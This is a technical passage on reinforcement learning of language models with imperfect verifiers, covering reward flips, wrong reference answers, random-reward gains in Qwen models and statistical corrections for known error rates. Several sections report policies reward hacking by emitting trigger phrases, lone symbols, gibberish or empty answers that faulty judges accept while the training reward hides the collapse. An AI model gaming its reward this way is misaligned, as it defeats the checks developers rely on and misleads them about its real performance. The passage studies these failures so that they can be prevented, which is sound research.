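A trigger phrase spreads only if the policy produces it often enough before learning a better way to earn the reward. If rollouts are independent, a phrase with a frequency of 12.8% appears at least once in 42% of groups of four rollouts, and one with a frequency of 5.9% in 22%. Correct answers earn the reward without the phrase, so once the policy solves most problems correctly, the phrase adds little reward and training does little to encourage it. A phrase that accompanies correct reasoning can spread even if it starts out rare, because rewards for the correct answers also reinforce the phrase.

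If the policy never produces output that triggers a verifier's fault, the fault has no effect on training. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as if the verifier had no fault. When the verifier accepted responses containing "python" only half the time, the models did not exploit the fault, presumably because correct answers earned more reward.

The initial false positive rate is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model performs after training. In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues narrowed the range of accepted answers to one side of the correct value. This halved the range and lowered the initial false positive rate, but the models did worse than with the full range, especially OLMo3. The researchers suggest that the one-sided rule taught the models to overestimate or underestimate.

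Occasionally using a perfect verifier could limit the damage. Using one at every tenth step made the plateaus temporary, but preventing the "python" collapse required one at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept writing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

These experiments cover one arithmetic task and faults that the researchers added on purpose. They show what systematic errors can do, but not how often ordinary verifiers contain faults that a policy will find.

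### Exploiting a real judge

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the policy found a fault in the verifier on its own. After about 450 steps, the reward from Math-Verify and their fine-tuned judge diverged from GPT-4o's grades. Accuracy on the test problems fell at that point, and training eventually collapsed.

The policy had begun to give answers consisting of a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long string of meaningless text. Math-Verify rejected these, but the trained judge accepted enough of them to reward the policy for giving them. In the runs that used Math-Verify alone or with the untrained judge, the training reward stayed close to the reward based on GPT-4o's judgments. The untrained judge also accepted many meaningless answers in separate tests, so a judge can have a weakness that the policy does not exploit in a particular run.

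The average score reported for the fine-tuned judge comes from the best point in training, so it does not reflect the later collapse. The last checkpoint performed much worse, but a developer watching only the training reward would have seen an improvement.

Gupta and Joshi describe other collapses of this kind. In one study, 94% of a policy's responses became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as correct. In another, five of ten runs on MATH collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so chance probably determined whether the policy found the fault.

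Some false positives that occur naturally are harmless. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of programming problems whose unit tests passed some wrong programs. These errors raised the training reward by 8.4 points without changing accuracy on other problems, and they did not become more common over 800 steps. A policy cannot easily exploit missing tests if different problems lack different tests.

### Flipped rewards and wrong reference answers

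Two 2026 studies with seemingly contradictory titles tested different kinds of error. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, report that models learn well from noisy rewards, while Zhu and Kang call noisy data destructive.

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and flipped all the rewards in a randomly chosen share of groups. When they flipped up to 20% of groups, the average score on 90 other problems stayed within one percentage point of the score without flips. At 30%, it stayed within about two points. These estimates are imprecise, and at 20% the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

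Flipping a whole group changes each reward $r$ to $1-r$, which reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability $q$, the average advantage is

$$(1-q)A+q(-A)=(1-2q)A$$

With 20% of groups flipped, the average advantage is 0.6 times the correct one and still has the right sign. The researchers chose new groups to flip each time, so no problem consistently had the wrong sign.

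Flipping individual rollouts did more harm than flipping whole groups. At a rate of 10%, Qwen3 8B's best score was 0.864 with individual flips, 0.891 with whole-group flips and 0.900 without errors. The comparison includes only two runs with individual flips, but the difference has a plausible explanation. If all eight rollouts are wrong, flipping the whole group leaves the rewards equal and the policy unchanged. With individual flips at 10%, at least one rollout gets an undeserved reward in 57% of such groups. The resulting updates have no consistent direction, so they add noise to training without teaching the policy a particular mistake.

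Zhu and Kang used wrong reference answers, which are more harmful because the error is the same every time the problem appears. They took these answers from a language model's mistakes, so a policy was likely to produce them too. According to Gupta and Joshi, average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 1.5 points lower when 10% of the references were wrong and 9.8 points lower when all were wrong.

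The formula for $J$ shows why these errors are worse than random flips. If the reference is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct answer, so $f=1$ and $J=-b$, where $b$ is the share of wrong answers that match the reference. The more often the policy gives the matching wrong answer, the more strongly training reinforces it. In a dataset where one reference in ten is wrong, the average $J$ may still be close to 0.9, but for the affected problems it is negative. An average error rate hides this difference between problems, which doesn't arise with random flips because they affect all problems equally.

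The distinction also matters for ordinary verifiers. A rule that misreads a reference answer will misread it every time the problem comes up, so its errors resemble Zhu and Kang's more than random flips. If the rule's only error is to reject correct answers, $J$ for that problem falls to zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem. If the rule also accepts a common mistake, the policy learns to make that mistake.

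### Qwen models and random rewards

If every reference is wrong, $J$ is zero or negative for every problem, and training should bring no improvement. Yet Egashira and colleagues describe the result of Zhu and Kang's experiment as a smaller gain. Something other than correct rewards must therefore have improved the model's test scores.

Other experiments suggest that the choice of model explains part of this. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced reference answers with the most common wrong answer among 96 responses from the model. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the reference answers were wrong. Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems, which suggests they had learned the wrong answers.

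Rewards unrelated to the answers can still raise a Qwen model's score. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Shao and colleagues in which random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. With random rewards, $J$ is zero, so the rewards gave the model no information about which answers were right. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on the 2025 AIME, which was newer than the model.

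Researchers disagree about the cause. The main explanations are:

- GRPO's limit on how far each update can change a response's probability may favour habits that the model already has. For Qwen2.5-Math, one of these is reasoning in the style of computer code, which often leads to correct answers.
- The model may have seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.
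- A model that is already good at a task may need little guidance from the reward. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues for this explanation, because models also tolerated poor rewards on some tasks where contamination could not account for it.

A large rise in score may also reflect better formatting. Lv and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B started at about 5% on MATH-500, but Huang and colleagues measured 64.6% for the same untrained model with their own setup. Most of the improvement to 72% therefore probably came from abilities the model already had. Lv and colleagues also rewarded phrases such as "First, I need to" without checking the answers, and the model still exceeded 70%.

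Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so it is hard to tell how much verifier error a policy can tolerate. A fair test needs a second model family, problems newer than the models, and a comparison run with random rewards. If random rewards produce nearly the same improvement as the faulty verifier, the result is weak evidence about the verifier.

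## Correcting the reward for known error rates

If a developer knows how often a verifier rejects correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, a short calculation can remove the effect of these errors on the average reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives two such corrections, called backward and forward. Both assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct.

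### The backward correction

With false positive rate $b$ and false negative rate $f$, a wrong answer earns $b$ on average and a correct one earns $b+J$, where $J=1-b-f$. Subtracting $b$ from every reward $r$ and dividing by $J$ moves these averages to 0 and 1:

$$\hat r=\frac{r-b}{J}\qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat r\mid c]=\frac{b+Jc-b}{J}=c$$

As before, $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The corrected reward is therefore unbiased, meaning its average equals the reward a perfect verifier would give.

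A verifier with $b$ = 1% and $f$ = 14% has $J$ = 0.85. The corrected reward is 0.99/0.85 = 1.165 for an accepted answer and −0.01/0.85 = −0.012 for a rejected one. A correct answer is accepted 86% of the time, so its average reward is 0.86 × 1.165 − 0.14 × 0.012 = 1. A wrong answer is accepted 1% of the time, so its average reward is 0.01 × 1.165 − 0.99 × 0.012 = 0.

The correction works only on average. A correct answer that the verifier rejects still gets −0.012, like any other rejected answer. The policy still learns nothing from a group in which the verifier rejects every correct rollout.

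Dividing by $J$ also magnifies the random part of the reward. The variance of the corrected reward is $f(1-f)/J^2$ for a correct answer and $b(1-b)/J^2$ for a wrong one. The table shows how quickly these variances grow. Its second row uses the error rates that Cai and colleagues measured for a model-based verifier on MATH-500. For a problem that the policy solves half the time, the last column gives the number of rollouts needed to estimate the policy's accuracy, as a multiple of the number needed with a perfect verifier.

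| $b$ | $f$ | $J$ | Variance, correct answer | Variance, wrong answer | Rollouts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 1.4 times |
| 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 3.8 times |
| 40% | 50% | 0.10 | 25 | 24 | 99 times |

The uncorrected reward is just as noisy relative to its signal, but its updates are small when $J$ is small. The correction makes those updates large and erratic.

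### The forward correction

The forward correction weights each rollout so that the average update points in the right direction. It needs only the false negative rate, $f$. Accepted answers get a weight of $f$, and rejected answers get a weight of $-(1-f)$.

With $f$ = 14%, the weights are 0.14 and −0.86. A correct answer has an average weight of 0.86 × 0.14 − 0.14 × 0.86 = 0. If $b$ is 1%, a wrong answer has an average weight of 0.01 × 0.14 − 0.99 × 0.86 = −0.85, which is $-J$. On average, the update makes wrong answers less likely and has no direct effect on correct ones. Because the probabilities of all responses add up to 1, correct answers become more likely, and the average update is exactly $J$ times the one a perfect verifier would produce. The false positive rate affects only the size of the update, so the developer doesn't need to know it.

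These weights never exceed 1 in size, so a small $J$ slows learning instead of making the steps erratic. Cai and colleagues found that the forward correction converged faster than the backward one and remained stable when errors were more frequent.

They estimate the false negative rate during training with an appeals mechanism, in which a small language model rechecks some of the answers that the rules rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi, rechecking about 10% of rejections is enough. Suppose the rules accept 400 of 1,000 rollouts and the small model rechecks 60 of the 600 rejections. If it finds six of the 60 correct, about 60 of the 600 rejected answers are probably correct, and the estimated rate is 60/(400 + 60), or 13%. This treats every accepted answer as correct, which is reasonable for most rules. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be from about 7% to 23%, so combining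 the counts from several training steps is better.

Gupta and Joshi report that, with artificial false negatives that depended on the answer's format, the forward correction scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 for uncorrected training. With real verifiers, the gain over a rule-based reward was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. Rules reject only about one in ten correct answers, so there was probably less for the correction to recover. In one uncorrected run, errors also damaged abilities outside mathematics. Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

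### Why the order of normalisation and correction matters

GRPO normalises rewards by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which undoes the backward correction if the training code has already applied it. Suppose the verifier with $J$ = 0.85 accepts two of eight rollouts. The corrected rewards are 1.165 and −0.012, their mean is 0.282 and their standard deviation is 0.509. An accepted rollout has an advantage of (1.165 − 0.282)/0.509 = +1.73, the same as without the correction. The forward weights have a similar problem because they equal the reward minus the constant $1-f$, which is removed when GRPO subtracts the mean. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues therefore apply their corrections after the normalisation.

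El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, correct the rewards first and change the normalisation instead. Their method subtracts the mean as usual but divides by an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free rewards would have had. To get this estimate, it takes the variance of the corrected rewards and subtracts the part that the verifier's errors contributed:

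$$Z=\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)-\frac{\bar r f(1-f)+(1-\bar r)\,b(1-b)}{J^2}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the mean corrected reward, and the advantages are $(\hat r_i-\bar r)/\sqrt Z$. In the example, $Z$ is about 0.24 and the advantages become +1.80 and −0.60, instead of +1.73 and −0.58. $Z$ can be negative in a small group, for instance when the model-based verifier in the table accepts one rollout in eight. The method then replaces $Z$ with a small positive number, which can make that group's advantages very large.

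The method is simpler for Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If the developer uses one pair of error rates for the whole dataset, $b$ cancels when the algorithm subtracts the mean, and the correction only multiplies every advantage by $1/J$. Raising the learning rate by the same factor and weakening the penalty for drifting from the starting policy would have the same effect. A developer who tunes these settings may therefore get most of the benefit without measuring any error rates.

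### El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments

El Mansouri and colleagues first trained two small models with Dr. GRPO on GSM8K and flipped the rewards at random, so that they knew the exact error rates. The table gives the models' accuracy after training, without and with the correction.

| $b$ | $f$ | Qwen3-0.6B, without | Qwen3-0.6B, with | Llama-3.2-1B, without | Llama-3.2-1B, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
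| 0% | 0% | 74.3% | – | 65.7% | – |
| 5% | 15% | 71.1% | 71.8% | 60.1% | 70.6% |
| 10% | 20% | 69.4% | 71.2% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| 20% | 30% | 65.9% | 70.6% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| 30% | 40% | 62.2% | 68.3% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| 40% | 50% | 48.4% | 56.3% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

The correction helped in every row and in six further tests on MATH with larger models. In three rows, the corrected Llama model scored higher than the one trained on error-free rewards. The researchers suggest that the correction may act as regularisation, which helps a model generalise. But the corrected reward has the same average as an error-free one and more noise, so the error-free run may have scored unusually low.

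They then used two real reward models as verifiers, turning each score into a 0 or a 1. To estimate the error rates, they set aside 20% of GSM8K and changed numbers in half of the correct answers to create wrong ones. Qwen3-0.6B gained 2.3 points with each reward model, while Llama-3.2-1B gained 4.5 points with one and 6.7 with the other. The altered answers are a weakness in this procedure, because a reward model may detect a changed number more easily than a mistake the policy makes.

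Their GRPO runs with Qwen3-0.6B show how much results can vary by chance. Correcting the rewards and then dividing by their ordinary standard deviation should change nothing, for the reason given above. Yet with one reward model, accuracy was 76.5% without the correction and 72.8% with this version. The full method reached 79.1%, a gain of 2.7 points, smaller than the gap between the two runs that should have been equivalent. El Mansouri and colleagues take the drop as evidence that the method needs both parts, but chance is a more likely cause. The individual gains are therefore uncertain, although the correction did better in all 20 mathematics comparisons with Dr. GRPO.

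### When errors depend on more than correctness

Real verifiers do not make errors at random. In Xin's audit, Math-Verify's LaTeX setting rejected 37.5% of equivalent sets but none of the 2,062 unreduced fractions. In the follow-up study of real rollouts, Xin found almost no correlation between errors in the same group when the answer included a unit written as text, but a correlation of 0.69 when it included square roots. Problem difficulty may explain part of the latter correlation.

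A single pair of rates cannot correct such differences. Suppose $b$ is 1% everywhere, but $f$ is 0% for half the problems and 28% for the other half. Then $J$ is 0.99 for the first half and 0.71 for the second. Dividing both by the average, 0.85, gives 1.16 and 0.84, so the first half still has about 1.4 times as much influence as the second.

The developer could estimate separate rates for each type of answer, but this takes a lot of labelled data. Estimating a $J$ of 0.85 to within 10% with 95% confidence requires about 1,200 correct and 1,200 wrong answers for each type, according to El Mansouri and colleagues' formula. The formula is conservative, so somewhat fewer may be enough.

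Wrong reference answers cause a more serious failure. For a problem with a wrong reference, $J$ is zero or negative, but the correction uses the positive average for the whole dataset, so the update still points the wrong way. Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with half of the references replaced by the model's own mistakes. They supplied the true error rates, which a developer would normally have to estimate. The correction still did not consistently improve on ordinary GRPO, and neither did four other modified algorithms. All five finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained with correct references.

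The training reward would not have revealed the problem. When all the reference answers were wrong, the policy's average reward was 149% higher than with correct ones, because the policy already tended to give those wrong answers.

According to Gupta and Joshi, no one has published a test of either correction against false positives that a policy can learn to exploit. The formulas suggest that both would fail. If the developer measures $b$ as 1% before training and the policy then finds a phrase that the verifier always accepts, the backward correction gives a reward of 1.165 for each use of the phrase, which is more than the uncorrected reward. The forward correction does not use $b$. The appeals mechanism would not detect the exploit either, because it rechecks only rejected answers.

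### The order of remedies

These limits are a reason to fix errors at their source first and correct the reward last. No single experiment establishes the following order, but separate studies support each step.

The developer should start by repairing extraction and parsing. These repairs take little effort and fix the verifier's errors on individual answers, which correcting the averages cannot do. Xin's audit traced most of Math-Verify's failures to whitespace and punctuation, but it included no training runs. The evidence that such repairs improve a policy is therefore indirect, and comes mainly from experiments in which the policy improved when a language model recovered wrongly rejected answers.

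The next step is to recheck the reference answers, because any later fallback or correction would rely on them. The best evidence comes from database queries, where Zhu and Kang trained five models on 600 tasks before and after correcting the references by hand. Training on the corrected references raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points. The forward correction did not close this gap, and it made one model significantly worse than plain GRPO.

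*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* points out that a reference affects training only if the policy can produce answers that match it. The most harmful wrong references are therefore the ones the policy often matches, and the training records show these problems as solved. Rechecking only the problems where every rollout fails would miss them, so the developer should also have a stronger model solve a sample of the problems the policy appears to get right.

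The third step is to add a model-based fallback for answers that the rules reject. TinyV and similar judges raised average scores by two to three points, but a poor judge can do more harm than the errors it fixes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with 81% accuracy or less left the policy worse than before training, while those with 92% or more improved it. They also describe making a judge harder to exploit by fine-tuning it on meaningless answers it had wrongly accepted. This cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and eliminated all eight collapses previously seen on two datasets. A new search still found inputs that the fine-tuned judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

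The developer should measure the remaining error rates and correct for them only after these steps, because each step changes the rates. If the repairs bring $b$ to 1% and $f$ to 3%, $J$ is 0.96 and the backward correction raises the reward for an accepted answer by only about 3%, too little to matter. The correction is more useful when $J$ stays low, as with El Mansouri and colleagues' two reward models, which had $J$ values of 0.46 and 0.59. Before relying on it, the developer should check that the error rates are similar across types of answer and that the policy has not learned to trigger false acceptances.
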